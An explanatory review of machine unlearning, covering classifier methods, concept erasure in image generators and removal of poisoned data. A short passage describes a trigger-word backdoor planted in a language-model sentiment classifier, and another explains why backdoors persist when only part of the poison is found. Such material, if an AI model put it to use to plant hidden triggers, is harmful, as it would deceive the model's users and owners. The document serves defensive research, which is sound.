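# Extending Machine Unlearning from Image Classifiers to Concept Erasure in Image Generators and Poison Removal in Language Models

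## Background: classifier unlearning, image generators and language models

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that some of its training data, or what the model learned from that data, no longer affects it. The term dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* described systems that could drop a piece of data together with everything computed from it. Their motives included privacy, security and sparing users unwanted recommendations. For example, a member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend who searched for a television quiz show, and his phone kept sending him news about the show even after he deleted the search. In security, an attacker can make a malware detector miss malware by adding crafted examples to its training data, and the operator then needs to remove the effect of those examples quickly.

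Cao and Yang rewrote fairly simple learning algorithms so that the model depended on the training data only through a few stored sums. To remove an example, the system subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. Removing one polluted example from Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took less than a second with the stored sums, compared with more than a day by retraining.

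Deep neural networks do not reduce to a few sums from which an example's contribution can be subtracted. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Machine Unlearning*. Training uses small random batches of data, each update to the network's weights depends on all the updates before it, and nobody has a practical way to measure what one example contributed to the final weights. Most later research tried to get around this problem, and most of it used image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers have since applied the word "unlearning" to much more, including artistic styles, dangerous knowledge and poisoned data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the word now covers two different problems.

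### The retrained model as the standard

An unlearning request splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples to remove, and a retain set, which holds the rest. A new model trained from random weights on the retain set alone cannot carry information specific to the forget set, so researchers judge other unlearning methods by how closely the models they produce match this retrained model.

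Strictly speaking, the standard is a distribution of models, because two training runs with different random seeds produce different weights. A careful comparison is therefore between unlearned models as a group and retrained models as a group. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) give the extreme example of a network with random weights, which holds nothing from the forget set but does not resemble any particular retrained model. Measuring distance from one retrained model can therefore penalise a model that has nothing left to remove.

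The drawback of retraining is the computation it requires for every request. This hardly matters for a small classifier. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, retrained one in about five minutes. But Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reported that training the strongest image generators of that time would take a single V100, then a common data-centre chip, 150 to 1,000 days. This gap helps explain why so much unlearning research has used small classifiers, for which a researcher can retrain the model and compare the unlearned version with it.

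Bourtoule and colleagues organize the initial training so that later retraining takes less computation. Their scheme, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The system combines the models' predictions, in the simplest case by majority vote. Within a shard, training adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice. When a deletion request arrives, the engineer loads the copy saved just before the example's slice was added and resumes training without the example. The removal is exact because the example influenced neither that copy nor the models trained on other shards.

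With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained network reduced that loss to about two points. Sharding also stops being worthwhile once the requests outnumber the shards by about three to one. A developer has to choose SISA before training begins, so it does not help with existing models.

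### Adjusting a classifier after training

Approximate unlearning is an attempt to match the retrained model's behaviour by adjusting the existing weights, which takes a fraction of the computation but comes without a proof that it succeeds. The methods are variations on gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure, which measures the model's loss (how badly its outputs fit the training examples) and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

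Fine-tuning here means continuing gradient descent on the retain set, in the hope that the network forgets what it learned from the forget set. But nothing in the procedure directly counteracts that learning, and a network that already fits the retain set well gets only small gradients. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, found that fine-tuning tends to keep the model useful but fails to make it forget.

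Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the update on forget-set examples, so the weights move in the direction that raises the loss. The usual loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. It can also hurt performance on the retain set, which depends on the same weights. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore recommend combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set.

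Random relabelling gives every forget-set image a randomly chosen wrong label, then briefly trains the model on the relabelled images. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, credit the method to Golatkar and colleagues (2020); Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh described a version in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020). A common form minimises the loss on the relabelled forget set plus an adjustable multiple of the loss on the retain set. Generators have no labels to replace, but *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a counterpart that trains the network towards meaningless output whenever it is given the condition to unlearn.

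Another family of methods changes only part of the network. Goel and colleagues proposed two baselines that change only the last *k* layers of a classifier. EU-k retrains those layers from scratch on the retain set, while CF-k fine-tunes them from their existing weights. Both take little compute, but how well they unlearn depends on *k*. They found that unlearning in the final layer alone removes only a small fraction of the information about the forget set, because earlier layers also contain some of it.

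SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, uses two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen. The other, the student, starts with the same weights and then trains to agree with the teacher on the retain set and to disagree with it on the forget set. The quantity to minimise is a weighted sum:

(gap between student and teacher on the retain set) + (ordinary loss on the retain set) − (gap between student and teacher on the forget set)

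The gap here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Pursuing both aims at once made the loss swing back and forth, so SCRUB alternates between a pass over the forget set to push the student away and a pass over the retain set to pull it back, then finishes with some extra retain-set passes. An optional "rewind" guards against pushing the student too far on the forget set. The engineer saves a copy of the student after every pass, measures the final student's error on new images of the same kind as the forget set, and goes back to the saved copy whose forget-set error is closest to that error.

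Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), from Foster and colleagues, involves no further training. It scores each weight's importance to a body of data by the average squared gradient, which roughly measures how much the model's output on that data changes when the weight changes. Let *F* be the score on the forget set and *D* the score on the full training data. If *F* is greater than α·*D*, SSD multiplies the weight by λ·*D*/*F* or 1, whichever is smaller. Otherwise, it leaves the weight unchanged. Foster and colleagues mostly used α = 10 and λ = 1 for their smaller network. With these settings, a weight that is 40 times as important to the forget set as to the full training data shrinks to a fortieth of its size, while one that is 8 times as important stays the same. They had to change only 1.7% of a network's weights to make it forget the class "rocket". SSD relies on the network storing what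 is peculiar to the forget set in separate weights, which seems less likely the more the forget set resembles the rest of the data.

### Measuring what is left

Papers on classifier unlearning usually report accuracy on the forget set, the retain set, and a test set of images the model never trained on. Many also report running time. A drop in accuracy on the retain or test set reveals collateral damage. Accuracy on the forget set is the easiest of the three to misread, though it seems like the obvious measure of success.

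Suppose a classifier is trained on 10,000 photographs of ten animals, 1,000 of each. A photographer asks the owner to remove 100 of the cat pictures. An engineer tries a fast unlearning method and, as a check, also retrains the model on the other 9,900 photographs, which include 900 cats.

| Model | The 100 removed cats | New cat photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% correct | 94% correct |
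| Retrained without the 100 | 94% correct | 94% correct |
| Fast method | 5% correct | 92% correct |

The retrained model never saw the photographer's 100 pictures during training, but it still labels 94 of them correctly because it learned about cats from the other 900. A good unlearned model should do the same. Training on the 100 pictures added only five correct answers, which the original model got by memorising those images. The fast method has made things worse, because a model that recognises everybody's cats except one photographer's reveals whose pictures it was trained on.

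Real experiments look much the same. In a test by Foster and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the original network correctly labelled 95.3% of 100 random images, and a network retrained without those images still labelled 94.1% of them correctly. A model retrained without a whole class scores zero on that class. Between these extremes, the score depends on the remaining data. A network retrained without pictures of rockets still put 11% of them into the right broad category, while one retrained without pictures of the sea got 91% of them right, presumably because plenty of other scenery looks similar. A score of zero is therefore correct in some cases and a sign of faulty unlearning in others. Foster and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work about a model that calls a Boeing aircraft a mushroom while recognising other aircraft. Such a model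 has learned to give a wrong answer, and the odd answer points an attacker to the deleted data.

The target score also depends on the purpose of unlearning. Kurmanji and colleagues want the error on the forget set to match the retrained model's when the aim is privacy, but to be as high as possible when the labels express a bias that the model should never reproduce.

Membership inference tests are meant to avoid the accuracy problem. They rely on the fact that a network tends to have a lower loss on examples it trained on than on similar new ones. The simplest version classifies every example with a loss below a set threshold as a member of the training set. A slightly better version trains a small classifier to distinguish the losses of forgotten examples from those of an equal number of test examples. If the classifier's accuracy is no better than 50%, the forgotten examples look like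 ones the model never trained on. Stronger versions train many "shadow" models, some with a given example and some without it, and check which group the model under test resembles. A single evaluation of this kind can require training hundreds of models.

Goel and colleagues point out that even a perfect membership test detects memorised examples but misses the broader patterns a model learned from them. To test for these patterns, they swap the labels of some images between two classes, train a model on the result, and use the swapped images as the forget set. They then count how often the unlearned model still confuses the two classes on new images. This test is more relevant to corrupted data than a membership test, because the damage appears on inputs that were never in the training set.

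### How an image generator follows a prompt

A classifier turns a picture into a label. A diffusion model produces the picture, and it learns to do so by removing noise. In the recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, each training step takes a picture x₀, picks a random number t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = √(ā_t) · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

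The factor ā_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so the picture has little noise at low t and is almost all noise at high t. The network receives the noisy picture and t, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise ε. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each of 1,000 steps, the network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts part of that prediction and adds a little fresh noise. A "cat" emerges gradually over the whole run, and no output of the network stands for "cat" the way a classifier's label does, so an unlearning method has no obvious output to suppress.

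Rombach and colleagues reduced the computation needed by moving this process into a compressed space. An encoder network shrinks each image to a compact code, the diffusion model adds and removes noise in that code, and a decoder turns the finished code back into pixels. Stable Diffusion, the generator used in much concept-erasure research, is a latent diffusion model of this kind.

The prompt comes in at every step. A text encoder first turns it into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Stable Diffusion typically uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes. Layers inside the noise-predicting network then combine the text with the picture by cross-attention. Each layer has three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and computes:

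- queries Q = W_Q · (features of the half-finished picture)
- keys K = W_K · (prompt vectors)
- values V = W_V · (prompt vectors)
- output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer compares the query at each location in the picture with the key of every token. The softmax turns these matches into positive weights that add up to 1, and the location receives the weighted sum of the tokens' values. Each word's weights across all locations form a map of where it influences the picture. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows these maps for the words "bear" and "bird" in one generated image. In these layers the text affects the picture only through W_K and W_V, so one can change what a word does by editing those two matrices and leaving most of the network alone.

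Cross-attention by itself follows prompts rather loosely. Generators strengthen it with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the program sometimes blanks out the prompt at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. When generating, it makes both predictions at each step and combines them:

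prediction = ε(no prompt) + w[ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

The term in brackets is the prediction with the prompt minus the prediction without it. With w = 0 the prompt has no effect, with w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction, and a w above 1 exaggerates the prompt's effect. For example, if the network predicts 0.2 at one point of the picture without the prompt and 0.5 with it, then w = 3 gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. (Ho and Salimans write an equivalent formula with a weight that is smaller by 1.) Stronger guidance produces cleaner images with less variety among them.

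Reversing the sign of the bracket in the same arithmetic moves the prediction in the opposite direction, away from the prompt. Concept erasure, which changes a generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content, draws heavily on this. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) starts from latent diffusion and guidance, as does *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), whose method steers the generator away from a concept while it is making the image.

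### Language models and poisoned data

A language model trains on text, which software first cuts into tokens. At each position the network receives the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really did come next, summed over the text:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | tokens before it)

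If the text reads "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss. A probability of 0.01 would add about 4.6. To generate text, the program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Developers usually follow this first, very large round of training with fine-tuning on a smaller collection, such as example responses to instructions.

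Gradient ascent and fine-tuning use the same formulas for language models as for classifiers, because there is still a loss to raise or lower. Relabelling requires choosing text to replace the original. The bigger difference is in the data, because the forget set is now a set of documents, and the same fact may also appear in documents outside it. The model can also state a fact in many ways, so a high loss on one sentence is weak evidence that unlearning has removed the fact.

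Data poisoning means planting altered or false examples in training data to change how a model behaves. Cao and Yang cite a crowdsourcing case in which wrong labels on just 3% of the training data significantly weakened a detector. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks by their goal. Indiscriminate attacks are meant to make the model worse at everything, while targeted attacks are meant to cause errors on a few chosen inputs and keep performance normal elsewhere.

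A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. Pawelczyk and colleagues use a language model that classifies texts as positive or negative, with a word such as "Disney" as the trigger. The attacker tampers with training examples that contain the word, and the model then gives the attacker's chosen label to new texts that mention Disney. It classifies other texts as before, so ordinary test accuracy can look normal despite the backdoor.

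Cao and Yang gave poison removal as one reason for unlearning, but later methods mostly grew out of privacy law. Bourtoule and colleagues explicitly excluded poisoning, arguing that their guarantee was far stricter than necessary, since the owner of a poisoned model only has to undo the harm to its performance. That is a weaker requirement in principle, but checking it means testing the model on inputs outside the forget set, because a backdoor does its damage on inputs that nobody has listed.

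## Removing listed examples versus removing a whole pattern

A photographer who wants 100 pictures removed from a classifier can list them. A company that wants its image generator to stop imitating a painter, or its language model to stop obeying a hidden trigger, usually has only some of the training examples responsible. Both can give an unlearning method a forget set, but the resulting models should differ. Triantafillou and colleagues call the photographer's task "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the company's task, which is to remove everything the model learned from a kind of data when the forget set holds only some examples of it. Most researchers use "unlearning" for both, so "pattern removal" is a clearer name for the company's task.

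### The (ε, δ) definition

Let D be the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure. Then A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) is the retrained model. An unlearning method U takes the original model, the forget set and the training data, and returns an adjusted model. The method is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

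Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

The probabilities are over random seeds. Any property a model might have must be about equally likely after unlearning and after retraining. For example, R could be the set of models that label a certain photograph "cat". If retraining produces such a model 20% of the time, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, unlearning must produce one between about 17% and 23% of the time. With ε = δ = 0, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

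Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, took this notion of closeness from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much a computation's output can reveal about any one person's data. They proved that their algorithms meet the definition for convex models, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. After each deletion, the basic algorithm takes a few gradient steps from the current model and adds enough random noise to hide the remaining distance from the best model. Deep networks are not convex, and Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) point out in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* that nobody knows the values of ε and δ for most approximate methods that work on them. Researchers therefore use accuracy and membership tests instead.

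Sometimes no method can meet the definition, because the information it needs is gone. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, study methods that receive only the model and the forget set, as many versions of gradient ascent do. One of their examples is a learner that stores only the smallest positive example it has seen. If one dataset has positive examples at 3 and 4, and another has them at 3 and 9, both produce the model "3". After the 3 is deleted, retraining would produce "4" for the first dataset and "9" for the second, but a forget-only method receives the same inputs in both cases, so it cannot match both results. For simple threshold learners of this kind, supporting the deletion of any m examples requires storing on the order of m times as much information about the data as ordinary training keeps. So even untraining may need access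 to the retain set.

### A reference model without the whole pattern

For pattern removal, Triantafillou and colleagues change the model that the method has to match. Let S_full be all the training examples that show some behaviour or concept, and let the forget set S contain representative examples from S_full. Pattern removal succeeds if the distribution of U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable from that of A(D∖S_full).

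The method must now match a model whose training also excluded examples outside the forget set. If the forget set contains all of S_full, the two tasks are the same. Triantafillou and colleagues call this a sketch of a definition and leave open how to measure "indistinguishable". The two inequalities above would work, with S_full in place of S on the retraining side.

Suppose an attacker plants 200 poisoned documents in a model's training data and the model's owner finds 40. Perfectly untraining the 40 gives a model like one trained with the other 160 still in the data, and that model may well have the backdoor. A membership test on the 40 would find no sign that the model trained on them, even though the same test could detect the other 160. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore consider a membership test on the forget set the wrong measure for pattern removal.

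Removing a whole pattern also poses a problem that untraining does not, because the same forget set can fit several patterns. Fifty harbour scenes by one painter could represent the painter, harbours or oil painting in general, so the engineer has to specify which of these the model should forget.

### When untraining changes nothing

How much a model changes when an example is left out of training depends on what the rest of the data would have taught it anyway. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with a memorization score from earlier theoretical work by Feldman. For a training example with input x_i and label y_i,

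mem(i) = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, f trained on D] − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, f trained on D without example i]

A clear photograph of a cat might get the label "cat" from 99% of the models that trained on it and 98% of those that did not, so its score is the difference, 0.01. If the photograph is mislabelled as "chair", models that train on it can learn that label, but hardly any others would guess it, so the score is close to 1.

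Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 pictures. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For every picture, they compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of the pictures in ImageNet scored 0.3 or more. Pictures with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

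Cross-influence is the same subtraction applied to a different example:

xinf(i, j) = Pr[f(x_j) = y_j, f trained on D] − Pr[f(x_j) = y_j, f trained on D without example i]

Feldman and Zhang estimated how much training on one picture helps a model classify a given test picture correctly. In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which training on a memorised picture raised the chance of a correct answer on the test picture by at least 0.15. Removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set, and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the test pictures in the pairs.

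With these two scores, Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish three results of untraining:

- If the forget set has low memorization scores and low cross-influence, the model does not change.
- If memorization is high and cross-influence is low, the model loses the listed examples and nothing else.
- If both are high, the model loses the listed examples and also gets worse on others.

Both scores measure one example at a time, so they are an imperfect guide to a large forget set. If the training data contains five copies of one odd photograph, each copy scores near zero because the model would learn the same thing from the other four, but deleting all five could change the model's answer. Differential privacy has a similar problem with groups. It limits the effect of any single example, so untraining one example from a differentially private model requires no change, but the standard limit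 loosens from ε to kε for k examples.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether leaving the original model unchanged can be good enough. They built three forget sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures each, using the pictures with the lowest, middle and highest memorization scores. To score each unlearned model, they measured its accuracy gaps from the retrained model on the forget, retain and test sets. They subtracted each gap from 1 and multiplied the results, so a perfect match scores 1. On the least memorized pictures, the original model scored well without unlearning. Random relabelling scored badly there because it pushed accuracy on the forget set below the retrained model's.

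They then combined 1,000 pictures from each level into one forget set. The best procedure left the least memorised pictures alone, used fine-tuning for the middle group, and used SalUn, a form of relabelling that changes only selected weights, for the most memorised. It scored 0.965, against 0.849 for the best single method applied to everything at once. Leaving the least memorised pictures alone would not work for pattern removal, because these easily predicted pictures are the ones whose pattern the model has learned best.

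### Fifty pictures out of a thousand

Suppose an image generator's training data includes 1,000 pictures in one painter's style, and the forget set contains 50 of them. The reference for untraining is a generator trained on the same data without those 50. It can still produce the style if the remaining 950 pictures are enough to learn it.

For Stable Diffusion, 950 pictures are almost certainly enough to imitate an artist. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin et al., 2024) estimated the minimum number needed. Training a separate generator for every possible number was impractical, so the study counted the training pictures for each style in two groups of 400 art styles, generated 1,000 images per style and looked for the count at which the likeness jumped. The threshold was between 112 and 241 pictures, depending on the group of artists and the version of Stable Diffusion.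 The estimate assumes that artists are comparable and that every picture teaches the model equally, neither of which is quite true, but 950 is about four times the highest threshold.

A perfectly untrained generator would therefore still produce images in the style. If the original generator had memorised one of the 50 canvases closely enough to reproduce it, the untrained one should no longer be able to. An untraining method would fail if it removed the whole style, because the retrained model still has it, whereas a pattern removal method would fail if the style survived, because its reference model was trained on none of the 1,000 pictures.

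By these estimates, the retrained model would lose the style once the forget set included between 760 and 889 of the pictures. Finding that many can be difficult. Verma and colleagues counted 19 training pictures for the painter Gustav Adolf Mossa under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa", so a caption search for the full name would have missed nearly all of them. It is also unclear whether pictures by a painter's imitators belong in S_full. They do if the target is the style, but perhaps not if it is the painter's own work.

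### Discovery rate and regularity

The 50 pictures are 5% of the thousand. For corrupted training data, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, call this fraction the discovery rate, meaning the share of corrupted examples that have been found. Untraining is enough when the rate is 100%, but at any lower rate the retain set still contains some corrupted examples. Removing corrupted data when perhaps only some of it has been found is called corrective unlearning, which Triantafillou and colleagues count as a kind of pattern removal.

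Schoepf and colleagues add a second dimension, regularity, which is how much the corrupted examples resemble one another. They suggest measuring it by how often a model trained on other corrupted examples predicts the corrupted label of one it hasn't seen. This is roughly the opposite of memorization. A model has to memorize a random wrong label, but it can predict the wrong label for a picture with a trigger after seeing that trigger in other pictures.

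Their chart covers only image classifiers, but style erasure fits on it easily because pictures in one style share a pattern by definition.

| Task | Discovery rate | Regularity |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a whole class | Usually 100% | High |
| Forgetting random examples | Usually 100% | Low |
| Correcting random wrong labels | Anything up to 100% | Low |
| Correcting labels swapped between two classes | Anything up to 100% | Medium |
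| Removing a trigger | Often well below 100% | High |
| Erasing a style from 50 of 1,000 pictures | 5% | High |

Most classifier research falls in the first two rows. Someone who knows only the name of a style and has none of the training pictures has a discovery rate of zero.

Missing some of the corrupted examples does more harm when the corruption follows a pattern. Suppose 500 training pictures have random wrong labels, and an engineer finds 400 and retrains the model on everything else. The 100 that remain teach it about 100 wrong answers and do little other damage. Now suppose the 500 pictures instead contain a trigger, such as a small coloured square, and are all labelled "airplane". The remaining 100 can teach the model that the square means "airplane", and it will then give that answer for any picture with the square, including the 400 that the engineer removed. In the experiments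 of Schoepf and colleagues, retraining after partial discovery failed more suddenly the more regular the corruption was. Regularity also helps the defender, because a few examples of the trigger could in principle be enough to find and remove what the model learned from all of them. Finding 400 random errors would not help to find the other 100.

### Objections and limits

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that nobody has precisely defined the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", which some researchers already use, and that it is unclear whether they describe a method's input or its result. In both versions of the painter example, the engineer supplies the same 50 pictures, but the result could be no visible change, the loss of one memorised canvas or the loss of the whole style. "Data unlearning" could describe any of these, and naming the reference model makes clear which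 one is meant.

Another objection is that each paper can state its own setting, so the field doesn't need common terms. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that getting a large and fast-growing field to agree on definitions is a big undertaking, but they expect it to help researchers share results and choose suitable tests. In one of their examples, from Li and others (2025), a language model stopped producing the target sentence after unlearning based on gradient ascent but still produced paraphrases of it. That is a failure if the goal was to remove the knowledge, but may not be one if the goal was to untrain a single sentence. A paper that stated its goal clearly would settle this without new vocabulary, so their reply is weaker here than the one about "data" and "concept".

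Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction but prefer the opposite names. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified forget set, and use words such as "suppression", "editing" or "refusal" for most other goals. The disagreement is partly substantive, because Triantafillou and colleagues define pattern removal by reference to a retrained model, whereas Yoon and colleagues think such goals depend on policy. "Forget Stephen King", for instance, could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or film adaptations, and the training data does not determine which. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers if each qualifier had its own standard of evidence.

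Triantafillou and colleagues admit that their definition does not fit every case. A network may learn to detect edges from almost any picture, so there is no natural S_full to leave out, and removing that ability would need a different definition. The definition is also hard to apply to large language models, because outside researchers usually cannot see the training data, do not know which examples produced a behaviour, and may be using a forget set that was never in the training data. In those cases, they cannot train the reference model. Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it trained on the data in question, and stating what the substitute leaves out.

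### The other meaning of "concept erasure"

Concept erasure in an image generator aims to stop the generator from drawing a concept. Researchers also use the phrase for removing a feature from a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, so that a classifier can't predict the feature from them. For example, someone might want to remove gender from the representations of a model that screens job applications.

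Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced a widely cited method of this kind in *LEACE* (2023). Let x be a representation and Z the label to hide. LEACE replaces x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here E[X] is the average representation. The matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with Z, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original representation removes the correlation with Z. LEACE changes the representations the least, in average squared distance, of all edits that remove the correlation by multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant.

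The guarantee is that no linear predictor of Z can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including the usual training loss for classifiers. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when every group has the same average representation. Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. For example, if everyone in group B has the value 0, while two-thirds of group A have −1 and one-third have 2, both averages are 0 and the guarantee holds. But a classifier that squares the number can separate the groups perfectly. Even the unsquared number carries some information, since a random member of group A ranks below a member of group B two times out of three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) includes the same warning about scores based on ranking.

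Neither meaning of concept erasure requires the edited model to match one retrained without S_full. *MidSteer* (2026) connects the two meanings through steering, which controls a generative model by changing its internal representations. It proves that steering to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE when the representations average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. The proof applies to linear predictors of the concept at the point of the edit. Later layers are not linear, so a generator could still draw the concept from information that a linear classifier cannot use.

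## Carrying classifier unlearning over to image generators

An obvious way to make an image generator forget something is to reuse the methods researchers built for classifiers. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning need only a loss to raise or lower, so they can also be applied to diffusion models. Fan and colleagues tried several of these methods in 2023 while developing SalUn (saliency unlearning), a form of relabelling that works on both classifiers and diffusion models.

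### Four methods told to forget airplanes

Fan and colleagues used a small diffusion model that was trained on CIFAR-10 and draws whichever of the ten classes the user names. They tried to stop it from drawing airplanes without harming the other nine classes. They applied gradient ascent, random relabelling, fine-tuning and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which adds to fine-tuning a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. For comparison, they also retrained the model without airplanes.

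Gradient ascent and relabelling damaged the images of other classes, such as cars and horses. After fine-tuning or ℓ1-sparse unlearning, the model still generated airplanes. The retrained model generated unrelated images when prompted for an airplane and generated the other classes well. The evidence is a grid of sample images without scores, so it is hard to tell how bad the damage was or whether other settings would have reduced it.

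Tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier would have predicted only half of the generator results. When Fan and colleagues made the classifier forget a whole class, gradient ascent cut accuracy on the retain set to 38.92%, and fine-tuning left 68.31% of the forgotten pictures correctly labelled. But with ℓ1-sparse unlearning, the classifier mislabelled every forgotten picture and still labelled 97.92% of the retain set correctly. Relabelling also did fairly well, with 89.33% of the forgotten pictures mislabelled and 99.92% of the retain set labelled correctly. Neither success carried over to the generator. One possible reason is that the generator has no separate output for each class. It uses the same noise-predicting weights for every class, 1,000 times per picture, so small errors can build up.

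### Choosing which weights to change

SalUn limits the damage by leaving half of the weights alone. It works in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set, using the original weights. For a classifier this is the usual classification loss, and for a generator it is the squared error of the noise prediction.
2. Take the absolute value of each weight's gradient and find the median. The mask *m* is 1 for weights at or above the median and 0 for the rest.
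3. Train the model on a relabelling loss, multiplying every update by *m* so that only the selected weights move.

If four weights have gradients of 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.05, the median absolute value is 0.2, so SalUn changes only the second and third weights. Unlike selective synaptic dampening, SalUn uses only the forget set to choose weights, so it can choose one that matters to every class.

Fan and colleagues found that the median works well enough as a default. When SalUn could change 90% of the generator's weights, it removed airplanes but made the pictures worse. When it could change only 10%, the generator still produced airplanes. On classifiers, the best share of weights to freeze grew with the size of the forget set.

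### From a wrong label to a wrong prediction

The relabelling losses for the two kinds of model have the same shape:

- Classifier: (average loss on forget-set pictures x with a wrong label y′) + α · (average loss on the retain set with the right labels)
- Generator: (average of ‖ε(x_t | c′) − ε(x_t | c)‖² on the forget set) + β · (ordinary noise-prediction loss on the retain set)

Relabelling a classifier means training it to output a different label. An image generator takes the class name as an input and outputs predicted noise, so it has no output label to change. SalUn runs the network twice on the same noisy airplane picture x_t, once with the correct name c ("airplane") and once with another name c′ (such as "horse"). The loss is the squared difference between the two predictions. If the network predicts 0.5 at some point of the picture for "airplane" and 0.2 for "horse", that point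 adds 0.09 to the loss, and training reduces the difference. Once the predictions match throughout the denoising process, a request for an airplane has the same effect as a request for a horse.

The first term would also fall to zero if "horse" came to mean airplane. The second term works against this because the retain set includes pictures of horses labelled "horse". SalUn therefore needs data to keep as well as data to forget. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (2025) criticises SalUn for assuming access to the full training set and proposes an alternative that uses only the data to be forgotten.

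### Results on classifiers

For the main classifier test, Fan and colleagues removed a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They compared each unlearned model with a retrained one on four measures and averaged the absolute differences into a single gap. The figures below are percentages, except for the gap and the running time.

| | Retrained | Plain relabelling | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
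| Forgotten pictures labelled wrongly | 5.24 | 7.61 | 2.85 |
| Retain-set accuracy | 100.00 | 99.67 | 99.62 |
| Test accuracy | 94.26 | 92.83 | 93.93 |
| Membership test score | 12.88 | 37.36 | 14.39 |
| Average gap | 0 | 7.15 | 1.15 |
| Running time (minutes) | 43.29 | 2.64 | 2.66 |

Most of the gap between plain relabelling and retraining comes from the membership test. Training on random labels presumably leaves the model less sure about the forgotten pictures than a retrained model would be. SalUn avoids most of this with almost no extra computation.

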